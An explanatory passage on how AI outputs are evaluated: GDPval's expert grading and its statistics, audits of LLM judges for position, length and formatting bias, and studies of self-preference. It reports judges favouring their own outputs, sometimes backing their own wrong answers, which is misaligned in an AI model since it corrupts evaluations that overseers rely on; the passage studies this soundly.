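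A client would also care about black squares, so caring about them doesn't make the graders biased. Patwardhan and colleagues see it as an advantage of the benchmark that experts consider structure and style as well as correctness. But a model can gain several points on GDPval without any improvement in its knowledge of nursing or law, so a higher win rate doesn't always indicate greater expertise.

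### How bad is a loss?

The team gave a sample of GPT-5's losing deliverables to new experts from the same occupations to find out whether the work was still usable. The experts rated about 29% of the deliverables as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, a category that includes errors like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Roughly half were acceptable but weaker than the human version. In the remaining 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first grader and preferred GPT-5's work.

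Adding those 23% to GPT-5's score would be a mistake, because the team did not regrade the wins. If GPT-5 loses 60 of every 100 comparisons and second graders reverse 23% of those losses, about 14 losses become wins. But if the second graders judge by the same standards as the first, they should also turn about 14 of the 40 other results into losses, which would leave the score unchanged. The regrading shows how uncertain a single verdict is, but it doesn't show that the first graders were unfair to GPT-5.

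The 23% may be too low. The experts chose from a list that included disagreeing with the original grader, so they presumably knew which side had won. People often hesitate to overturn a colleague's verdict.

### Seventy-one per cent agreement

Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement between graders by turning each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For two graders with scores H1 and H2,

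agreement = E[1 − |H1 − H2|]

where E means the average over pairs of graders. Two graders who give the same verdict score 1. If one prefers the model and the other calls a tie, they score 0.5, and if they prefer opposite sides, they score 0. Suppose three concierges grade the same PDF, and their verdicts are a win, a tie and a loss. The three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so agreement on that PDF is 33%.

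The average for human experts was 70.8%. Two graders who flip coins and never call a tie would reach 50%. If graders pick among the three verdicts at random, they give the same one a third of the time. They are half a point apart in four cases out of nine, and on opposite sides in the other two:

chance agreement = 3/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 0.5 + 2/9 × 0 = 5/9 ≈ 56%

The experts therefore did better than chance, but not by much. The next table corrects for chance as Cohen's kappa does. Its second row covers the automated grader, an AI judge that OpenAI built to imitate the experts.

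| Pair of graders | Raw agreement | Corrected, if chance is 50% | Corrected, if chance is 56% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | 70.8% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Human expert and automated grader | 65.7% | 0.31 | 0.23 |

By comparison, two teachers judging which pupil's writing is better agree about 85% of the time. A GDPval deliverable may be a slide deck or a spreadsheet that took a day to make, and graders can reasonably differ over which of its qualities matter most.

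In a lopsided contest, chance agreement is even higher. If a model wins one comparison in eight and loses the rest, two graders who guess in those proportions will agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues found the highest agreement on the weakest models, and suggest this is because those models' work is easier to distinguish from a professional's. That is plausible, but part of the effect would appear even if graders knew only that weak models usually lose and guessed accordingly.

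### One verdict and two thousand

How far can anyone trust a single expert? Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that nobody calls a tie, and that each expert finds the right answer with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.708, which gives a ≈ 0.82

On these assumptions, one expert picks the wrong deliverable almost one time in five, while the majority verdict of three experts would be wrong about 8% of the time. If graders share a preference, such as one for attractive slides, using a majority verdict reduces errors by less than this.

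The average over a whole benchmark is much steadier. With 1,980 independent verdicts, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The verdicts aren't independent, though, because all nine comparisons for a model on one task involve the same human deliverable. If those nine verdicts always agreed, there would effectively be only 220 verdicts, and the standard error would be 3.4 points. The true standard error is between these two figures, and even 3.4 points is small compared with the rise from 47.6% to 74%.

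But averaging doesn't remove every effect of grader error. Suppose a model's work is better than the professional's on 90 tasks out of 100, and graders are right 82% of the time. The model wins about 74 verdicts on those 90 tasks and about 2 more by mistake on the other ten, so its measured win rate is about 76% instead of 90%. Grader errors pull every win rate towards 50%, and averaging more verdicts would only make the 76% estimate more precise.

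This calculation assumes that there is a right answer. If one concierge cares most about branding and another about completeness, they may disagree without either making a mistake. In that case, the 76% is an accurate estimate of how often a professional would prefer the model's work, which may be what a company choosing a model wants to know.

### The automated grader and the tasks it cannot grade

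The automated grader, which OpenAI built on GPT-5, also makes pairwise comparisons. It receives the request, the reference files, both deliverables and a rubric. Experts trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and another expert from the occupation reviewed them. An AI model then suggested refinements, which an expert checked. The grader costs little to run, but preparing the rubrics took a good deal of expert work.

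Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader's 65.7% agreement with humans as within 5% of the agreement between humans. But the gap is wider when only agreement above chance is counted. The grader's agreement with the experts is then about three quarters of the experts' agreement with each other if chance is 50%, and about two thirds if it is 56%. The grader also agreed less with the experts on the work of OpenAI's more capable models.

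These figures, including the 65.7%, describe the grader only on work it can handle. The team left out 12 of the 220 tasks as ungradable. The grader has no internet access, so it cannot judge a task that requires finding music online. It can run only Python code, which ruled out three software tasks. It also has trouble transcribing speech and understanding other sounds. The team also dropped any sample on which the grader crashed or failed to return a valid score.

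Missing fonts could bias the automated grader's remaining verdicts in favour of the AI's deliverable. The grader's system lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so some human deliverables look different there than on the author's computer. An expert who sees a broken layout might guess the cause, but the automated grader may treat it as a flaw in the work.

OpenAI does not use the automated grader in place of experts, because the grader is not yet as reliable. The company offers it to outside researchers as an experimental service, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend having humans compare the work.

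### Grading blind when style gives the author away

OpenAI's announcement describes the comparisons as blind, meaning that graders didn't know which work was AI-generated. The paper qualifies this in a footnote. The team removed model names from the filenames, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Many black squares in a PDF would probably have identified GPT-5 as well.

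Graders can be biased if they guess which deliverable a person made, even if they can't identify the model. A lawyer who worries about losing work to AI might mark the AI's brief down, and one who is impressed by the technology might mark it up. Unlike position bias, this bias can't be fixed by changing the order of the deliverables.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They say they kept the comparisons as blind as possible and left style alone because changing it would have changed what they were testing. That is a fair defence, since a reader at work would see the em dashes too, but it leaves the size of any bias unknown. The paper doesn't report a test in which graders guessed the author after each verdict, which would have let the team compare the win rates of graders who guessed correctly with those of graders who did not.

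### One person's work as the bar

A model's score also depends on the human work it is compared with. Each task has a single human deliverable, made by the expert who wrote the task. If a model and this expert were evenly matched, the model would win half the time. If the deliverable came instead from a colleague whose work was 100 Elo points stronger, the same model work would win only 36% of the time.

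Averaging over 220 tasks partly cancels out unusually good and unusually poor deliverables, but it does not remove the effect of how the experts were selected. OpenAI accepted one applicant in ten, which suggests that the experts were better than the average professional. They also had the advantage of setting their own tasks, though they may have put less care into a benchmark than into work for a client they could lose. A score of 74% therefore means that a model usually matches or beats the deliverable that one experienced professional submitted for the task. Grading a second professional's deliverable for each task in the same way would show how often one human beats another.

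Patwardhan and colleagues present the choice of baseline as a strength because they can replace the human work with that of ever stronger models, so the benchmark always leaves room to measure improvement. This makes statistical sense because lopsided comparisons add little information. At a win rate of 85%, an evaluator needs roughly twice as many verdicts to learn the same amount as at 50%. But once the baseline is another model's work, the score no longer measures how AI compares with a professional.

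### One request, one answer

Each GDPval request contains everything the model needs, and the model gets one attempt. At work, a lawyer may have to talk to a client to find out that they need a brief, then revise it after the client comments. OpenAI gives a similar example and plans more interactive tasks. The benchmark also leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, private personal data or dealing with other people.

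Patwardhan and colleagues tested part of this objection. They cut the requests to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so its win rates can't be compared with the main results. It suggests, though, that scores on fully specified tasks overstate how well the same model would do with a vague request.

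A win rate also says little about time saved until someone includes the cost of checking the work. The team estimated the time for a professional who tries the model once and redoes the task if the result is not good enough:

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to do a task, reviewing its output took 109, and a professional working alone took 404. GPT-5 won 39% of the time, so if the professional reviews its output and redoes the task after every loss, the average total is about 360 minutes. The model alone was 90 times faster than the professional, but the whole process was only 1.12 times faster. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished sooner without the model. The estimate understates GPT-5's benefit by assuming that every loss must be redone, since about half of its losses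 were acceptable. But it leaves out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, which would reduce the benefit.

In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar compared GDPval scores with business customers' use of the company's most capable models. They found that use tended to grow faster in departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the data are also compatible with no relationship.

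## Position, length and format: audits of LLM judges

LLM judges became popular after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Each question in MT-Bench has two parts, such as a request for a travel blog about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The researchers had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six chatbots, and had GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, do the same. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, and two humans agreed with each other 81%. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

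Zheng and colleagues also described position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference, though they could not tell from their data whether the last was real. To measure position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each pair of very similar answers to the judges in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. To test for verbosity bias, they took 23 answers that contained a list, had GPT-4 reword every item, and added the reworded items above the originals. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

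### An audit of 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models, from nine providers by the paper's count. The test material was 2,391 comparisons with human verdicts from MT-Bench, 350 items labelled for correctness rather than taste from JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer from RewardBench. RewardBench's standard files always put the better answer first, which would give a perfect score to a judge that always picked the first answer, so Norman and colleagues randomised the order.

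The researchers ran three protocols. In the agreement protocol, a judge graded each item once, and they compared its verdict with the benchmark's label. In the consistency protocol, the judge graded each pair three to five times in both orders, which showed whether its verdict changed when it graded the same pair again or when the answers were swapped. The bias audit, which used only MT-Bench, tested whether an answer's position or length predicted the verdict. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum, so judges that reason at length before deciding might do better or worse.

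### Why 83% agreement became a kappa of 0.45

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement makes judges look much better than they are.

Correcting for chance can't explain a drop that large. If judges choose among three verdicts and chance agreement is a third, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.78. The likely reason for the rest is that the raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while kappa seems to include them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested one of the same models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and counted ties in both figures:

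| Gemini 2.5 Pro on MT-Bench | Result |
|---|---|
| Agreement without ties (Norman and colleagues) | 82.9% |
| Agreement with ties (Soumik) | 66.0% |
| Kappa (Soumik) | 0.455 |
| Kappa (Norman and colleagues) | 0.447 |

Including ties lowers the figure by about 17 points, because the judge, Gemini, called only 12 ties in 400 comparisons while the humans called 97. Correcting for chance as well lowers it by about 21 more.

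The judges' kappa of 0.45 looks better when compared with agreement between humans. Humans in the 2023 study agreed with each other 63% of the time with ties included, which gives a kappa of about 0.44 if chance agreement is one third. So the judges seem to agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. On RewardBench, where every pair has a better answer, kappa was only about 10 points below raw agreement on average, and it reached 0.90 for the best judge.

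### A good judge on one benchmark

Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. The ranks of eleven judges varied by at least four places across the three benchmarks, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were in the top four on all of them.

Some of this movement is noise. The MT-Bench kappas all lie within 0.135 of each other, so neighbouring judges differ by less than 0.01 on average, while the standard error of each kappa, with 2,391 comparisons, is roughly 0.015. But the JudgeBench kappas run from 0.27 to 0.88, which is too wide a range to be noise. JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer, and a judge may be unable to do that even if it shares people's taste in chatbot answers. An evaluator who wants a judge for legal memos should therefore test candidates on legal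 memos that experts have already graded.

### Reliable and biased

In an audit by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time it was given the same pairs in the same order. Its test-retest reliability on MT-Bench was 0.992, the highest in the audit, but it also had the strongest position bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-strongest bias. Norman and colleagues call this the consistency-bias paradox. It occurs because they ran every judge at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model choose its most likely output, so repeating a prompt mostly repeats the verdict, whether or not it is biased.

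The audit has two measures of order effects. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which swapping the answers changes the verdict. The position bias index is meant to show how far the flips lean towards one position, and it separates judges that the flip rate can't:

| Judge, on MT-Bench | Flip rate | Position bias index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 0.192 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 18.1% | 0.020 |
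| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.004 |

Qwen and MiniMax flip about equally often, but MiniMax's flips go in both directions and mostly cancel out. The paper defines the index as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. By that definition, Qwen's index of 0.192 would mean that it picked the first answer 69% of the time, but a flip rate of 19% could raise that share only to about 60%. The index is therefore safer for ranking judges than for estimating how many wins an answer gains from its position.

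### Why close calls flip

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in an unrelated study also called *Judging the Judges*, measured position bias in 15 LLM judges with more than 150,000 evaluations. The answers came from about 40 models and covered 22 tasks. The researchers checked whether a judge repeated its verdict when shown the same comparison again, whether it chose the same answer after the two answers switched places, and whether its inconsistent verdicts favoured one position. They used the repeated trials to rule out chance as the source of the bias. Prompt length had little effect on position bias, but the gap in quality between the two answers had a strong effect.

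A small addition to the Bradley-Terry model shows why. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting LLM judges, treats the order of the answers as an extra term in that model. On the Elo scale, the answer shown first gets a bonus of b points:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_first − R_second + b)/400))

With a bonus of 100 points, A's chance of winning depends on the order as follows:

| A's true lead | A wins if shown first | A wins if shown second | Difference |
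|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 64% | 36% | 28 points |
| 400 points | 95% | 85% | 10 points |
| 800 points | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

The bonus is the same in every row, but it only matters much when the answers are close, which is when evaluators most need a good judge.

Whether a judge can call a tie also helps explain why studies report such different flip rates. GPT-oss 120B flipped on 5% of MT-Bench pairs in the audit. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), where it had to pick a winner, it flipped on 24% of 1,200 pairs. That was the lowest rate among four judges, and DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped on 53%. A judge that can't call a tie may choose between near-equal answers by their position.

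The direction of the bias also varies. The 2023 judges mostly favoured the first answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in both orderings on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on only one. The same model had a bias index of just 0.041 on MT-Bench.

Stronger judges change their verdicts less often when the order of the answers is swapped. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer often looks better. The swap changed 32% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and 12% to 15% of verdicts from four MiniMax models.

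### Does padding still work?

The audit found almost no verbosity bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. A month later, Yang, Hou and Yang reported that padding still swayed judges. They added the same harmless filler text to answers and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. The paper gives no formula for these figures, so they show which judges are more easily swayed but can't be read as a share of verdicts. Few evaluators would use Qwen3-1.7B, because it was right on only 46% of LLMBar pairs, which is worse than chance.

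MiniMax M2.7 was a judge in both studies. Its correlation in the audit was 0.0004, so the difference between the results can't come only from the choice of judges. Soumik's experiment, whose five judges were all in the audit, also suggests this. He had a model expand 50 short answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts, then had the judges compare the two versions. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one.

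| Judge | Correlation with length, unaltered answers | Preference for expanded answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, the last two scores are too close to zero to show a preference. The other three judges clearly favored the longer versions, which the audit had not detected.

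The audit and the padding experiments measure different things, so both results can be right. In unaltered answers, a long answer may win because it is thorough or lose because it rambles, and across thousands of comparisons these effects can cancel out. An experiment that adds filler keeps the content the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the filler. The experiments are therefore the better guide for anyone worried about developers padding their models' answers.

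The audit's figures are puzzling even for ordinary answers. According to *InspectorRAGet* (2024), an analysis tool that its developers tried on the MT-Bench data, longer answers won more often with both human and GPT-4 judges. A judge that only copied the humans should therefore show some correlation with length. Perhaps chatbots that write longer answers win more often overall, but length only weakly predicts the winner of a single comparison. Norman and colleagues warn that they used one prompt and one measure, and they don't claim that verbosity bias is gone.

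Preferring a longer answer can also be reasonable. Soumik gave his judges 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other stopped after about 40% of the text. Every judge chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

### Twelve biases, and one that isn't on the list

In *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), Ye, Wang and colleagues list twelve biases and test six LLM judges for them. They change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. For authority bias, a model adds an invented book citation to an answer. For bandwagon bias, the prompt says that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. Other tests change the emotional tone of an answer, reveal which model wrote it, or mention that its author loves pasta. No More Marking's test with invented experts worked similarly.

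Formatting was the strongest bias Soumik found, though it isn't among the twelve. He had a model write the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. He then showed the judges each pair in both orders. On a scale where +1 means always choosing markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored +0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 +0.68, Llama +0.40 and GPT-4o +0.10.

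Headings may make an answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two people and 30 pairs are weak evidence of bias, especially for the judge at 73%, and the two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. The preference was strongest in mathematics and factual questions, where structure may help, and weak in creative writing. But a judge that chooses markdown 97% of the time when readers are nearly indifferent will reward a chatbot for its formatting.

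### What order swapping fixes

Showing each pair once in random order is the cheapest remedy for position bias, but it cancels the bias only on average. Some individual verdicts still depend on the order, and the evaluator can't tell which ones.

Zheng and colleagues instead ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer twice. They counted any other result as a tie. Soumik's counts for Gemini 2.5 Pro show the effect of this rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. "First" means first in the original order, and each tie counts as half a win.

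| | First answer wins | Second answer wins | Ties | First answer's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, one order | 214 | 174 | 12 | 55.0% |
| Judge, both orders | 180 | 166 | 54 | 51.8% |
| Human verdicts | 158 | 145 | 97 | 51.6% |

In the second run, 42 wins became ties, and 34 of those wins had gone to the answer shown first. The advantage of being shown first fell from 35 Elo points to 12, which almost exactly matches the human result.

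Swapping removed a bias in the judge's average results but hardly improved its individual verdicts. Agreement with humans rose only from 66.0% to 66.7%. Of the 42 new ties, 19 matched a human tie, 16 replaced a correct verdict, and 7 replaced one wrong verdict with another.

The first answer's win rate also fell for the other four judges, which suggests that they all slightly favoured the first answer. Soumik still calls position bias negligible, because his judges showed almost none on pairs of identical answers. That test is too easy, since the 2023 judges also called a tie whenever the two answers were identical but had severe position bias when the answers were similar.

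Turning disagreements between the two orders into ties lowers accuracy when one answer is always better, as on LLMBar. Judging in both orders there lowered accuracy for all five judges, from a drop of 1.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 11 points for GPT-4o. If a judge picks A in one order and B in the other, one of its verdicts must be right, but only by luck. A tie represents the judge's inconsistency more accurately, even though it counts as an error on the benchmark.

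Swapping the order of the answers doubles the number of judgments and, as expected, had little effect on Soumik's markdown scores. Switching from comparisons to a rubric does not entirely remove order effects either. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), changing the order of the criteria in the prompt changed the scores. Even for the least biased judge, balancing the order instead of keeping it fixed changed which answer ranked first for 21% to 38% of prompts.

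### Correcting for length

AlpacaEval is a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction, which *RainbowPO* (2024) summarises. For each model, the evaluator fits a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers, then uses it to estimate how often the model would win if the lengths were equal.

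A model that wins 60% of its comparisons has a lead of 70 Elo points. If the regression attributes 50 of those points to length, the remaining 20 give a corrected win rate of about 53%. On AlpacaEval, correcting for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98.

Length can still affect win rates that have been corrected for it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a model that can write to a requested length. Changing only the requested length moved the model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

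The correction can also remove credit that an answer deserves. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts a 2024 argument that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If useful additions, like the warning in memo B, usually make memos longer, the regression will count part of their value as an effect of length and subtract it.

### Changing the prompt

Judges in the 2023 study favoured answers based on order and length even though the standard prompt told them to ignore both. Adding three worked examples of good judgements raised GPT-4's consistency after a swap from 65% to 77.5%, but quadrupled the cost. Zheng and colleagues didn't adopt the examples, partly because a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. For mathematics, they had the judge solve the problem on its own first, then included its solution in the grading prompt. In a test of ten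 questions, each judged in both orders, this reduced the number of times GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer from 14 out of 20 to 3.

Asking a judge for step-by-step analysis before the verdict has mixed effects. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74% to 87% and cut its markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49. But it also led GPT-4o, which had been neutral about filler, to prefer the longer version (a score of +0.26). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges showed extreme position bias less often when they did not write out their reasoning first.

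Soumik also combined step-by-step analysis, a five-part rubric and judging each pair in both orders. This gave the best agreement with humans in his study, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rose from 58% to 69.5%, but its preference for markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73, which measuring agreement alone would not have shown.

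## Self-preference, and a study that took its judge from a rival company

To test judges for a bias towards markdown, Soumik showed them the same content with and without formatting. Researchers can't test for self-preference that directly, because two models given the same request write different memos. They can change the label that tells a judge who wrote an output, as Ye and colleagues did, but most evaluators hide the author's name, so any self-preference has to come from the text. A judge may also prefer its own memo because that memo is better, which will often be the case since evaluators tend to pick strong models as judges.

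### What to subtract

As with other biases, evaluators need independent verdicts on the same pairs to compare with the judge's. Suppose a model writes 100 memos, and each competes with a rival's memo for the same task. As the judge, the model chooses its own memo 70 times. Experts who read the same pairs choose its memo 60 times, so most of the preference was deserved and the bias is 10 points:

bias = how often the judge chooses its own output − how often independent graders choose it

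The independent verdicts can come from people, from an answer key, or from other models, though other models may share the judge's taste.

In GDPval, OpenAI's GPT-5 grader agreed with the experts less often on work from OpenAI's stronger models. This could be self-preference, but close contests could also explain it, since they lower agreement between humans too. Agreement falls whether a grader is too kind or too harsh, so low agreement alone doesn't show that the grader favoured OpenAI. To find out, someone would have to subtract the win rate the experts gave each company's models from the win rate the grader gave them.

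### The early finding

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. Each model then compared its own summaries with the human ones and those of the other models. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the judge's confidence in its own summary. All three models favoured their own summaries, most strongly over the human ones.

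The data include no human verdicts to subtract, but adding together two models' confidence in their own summaries provides a partial substitute. Suppose GPT-4 is 70% confident in its own summaries over GPT-3.5's, and GPT-3.5 is 50% confident in its own over GPT-4's. The total is 120%. It would be 100% if the two judges agreed about quality, or if both chose at random. The total was above 100% for every pair of models, so on at least some articles both judges preferred their own summaries, and they can't both have been right.

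Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own summaries because they recognised them. GPT-4 could pick out its own summary 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with the name of the other summary's author. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name, but on the other set the labels made no clear difference.

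Panickssery and colleagues call this initial evidence and acknowledge that they did not control for the quality of the summaries. A simpler explanation also fits much of the evidence. A model that favours short, plain summaries will write them, and will prefer them whoever the author is. Either bias makes the ranking unfair, but a judge with a style preference will also favour other models that write in that style.

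### Usually right, and stubborn when wrong

With an answer key, researchers can check whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. Eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders. Models that did better on the tasks preferred their own answers more, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82.

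Most of that preference was justified. The researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. When Qwen2.5 72B, one of the strongest judges, chose its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers, but when they did give one, they tended to choose it over the correct answer more often.

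The two results are compatible because a strong model's mistakes are rare. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs. If the judge chooses its own answer in all 96, and in three of the other four, then 97% of its votes for itself are right. But it also chose its own answer in three of the four cases where that answer was wrong, which an overall accuracy figure would not reveal. The problem matters most on hard tasks, where even strong models are often wrong and evaluators are least able to check.

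### Replacing the judge's answer with someone else's

When a judge picks its own wrong answer, the cause may be a lack of ability rather than self-preference. A model that got an algebra problem wrong probably can't identify which of two solutions is right, so it may pick at random or choose whichever one matches its own mistaken result.

Random guessing can look like a large self-preference bias. Suppose a weak model's answer is better than a strong rival's in only 20 of 100 pairs. If the weak model judges by flipping a coin, it will choose its own answer about 50 times, which is 30 more than it should and gives an apparent bias of 30 percentage points. The coin flips would favor any other equally weak model by the same amount.

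Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a reference answer and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own answer. Then they replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, which was also worse than the reference, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for that one.

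self-preference = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer)

In the second comparison the judge has no answer of its own to prefer, but the question is just as hard. The researchers added this control to four earlier experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets. Some of the results for reading comprehension and for AlpacaEval's open-ended prompts were:

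| Judge | Task | Votes for its own worse answer | Left after the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | 6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Open-ended prompts | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Open-ended prompts | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Open-ended prompts | 22.3% | 11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Open-ended prompts | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

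The smallest Qwen model judged almost at random, and the control removed its apparent self-preference entirely. The 32-billion-parameter version voted for its own worse answers less than half as often as the smallest did, but about half of that rate was specific to its own answers. On the open-ended prompts, the self-preference left after the control grew with model size in the Qwen family, from roughly zero in the three smallest models to 11.9 points in the largest. So the control makes self-preference look like a smaller problem overall, but using better judges will not necessarily fix it.

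Across the experiments, about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. In the paper's introduction, 89.6% is the average share of measured self-preference attributed to the judges' uncertainty, but the abstract has a different explanation of the figure, so the results for individual judges are safer to rely on. The control may also subtract too much. If the replacement answer comes from another model in the judge's family, a preference for that family will appear in both measurements and cancel out.

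The two studies reached different conclusions about whether reasoning helps. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges backed their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step first. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. Both findings could be right if reasoning mainly helps a judge spot a wrong answer, whoever wrote it.

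### When there is no answer key

Memos and essays have no answer key, so researchers often get independent verdicts from other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference as the difference between a judge's scores for its own responses and "gold" judgements of the same responses. Roytburg and colleagues repeated that experiment using majority votes by GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold judgements.

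Self-preference varies widely between judges. *UDA* (2025), which proposes a way to correct pairwise judges, compared how models rated their own answers with how other judges rated them. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot prompts, the bias ranged from −38% to +90%. Because some models under-rated themselves, subtracting a fixed number of points from every judge's rating of its own answers would make some rankings worse.

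Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026), in *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested judges on text closer to ordinary writing. They collected definitions from five English dictionaries and four LLMs, and had the same four LLMs judge them in 8,000 blind comparisons. Self-preference reached 73.3 percentage points for the most biased judge. The judges also chose the first definition 65.7% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 113 Elo points. They agreed moderately with each other, with a kappa of 0.357 (using a version for more than two graders).

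The models' definitions were shorter than the dictionaries', so verbosity bias can't explain the preference. But readers may also prefer short, clear definitions. Without their verdicts on the same pairs, we can't tell how many of the 73.3 points reflect better definitions rather than bias. The result is still a good reason not to let a model judge its own work unchecked, though it is a poor estimate of how biased such a judge would be on another task.

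### Anthropic asks GPT-5 for a second opinion

A company that uses its own model to grade its own chatbot can at least repeat the grading with a competitor's model. In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade how even-handedly chatbots, including Claude, treat opposing political views. The grader reads a chatbot's answers to two requests from opposite sides of an issue. An appendix describes running GPT-5 as the grader on a subsample of 250 prompts.

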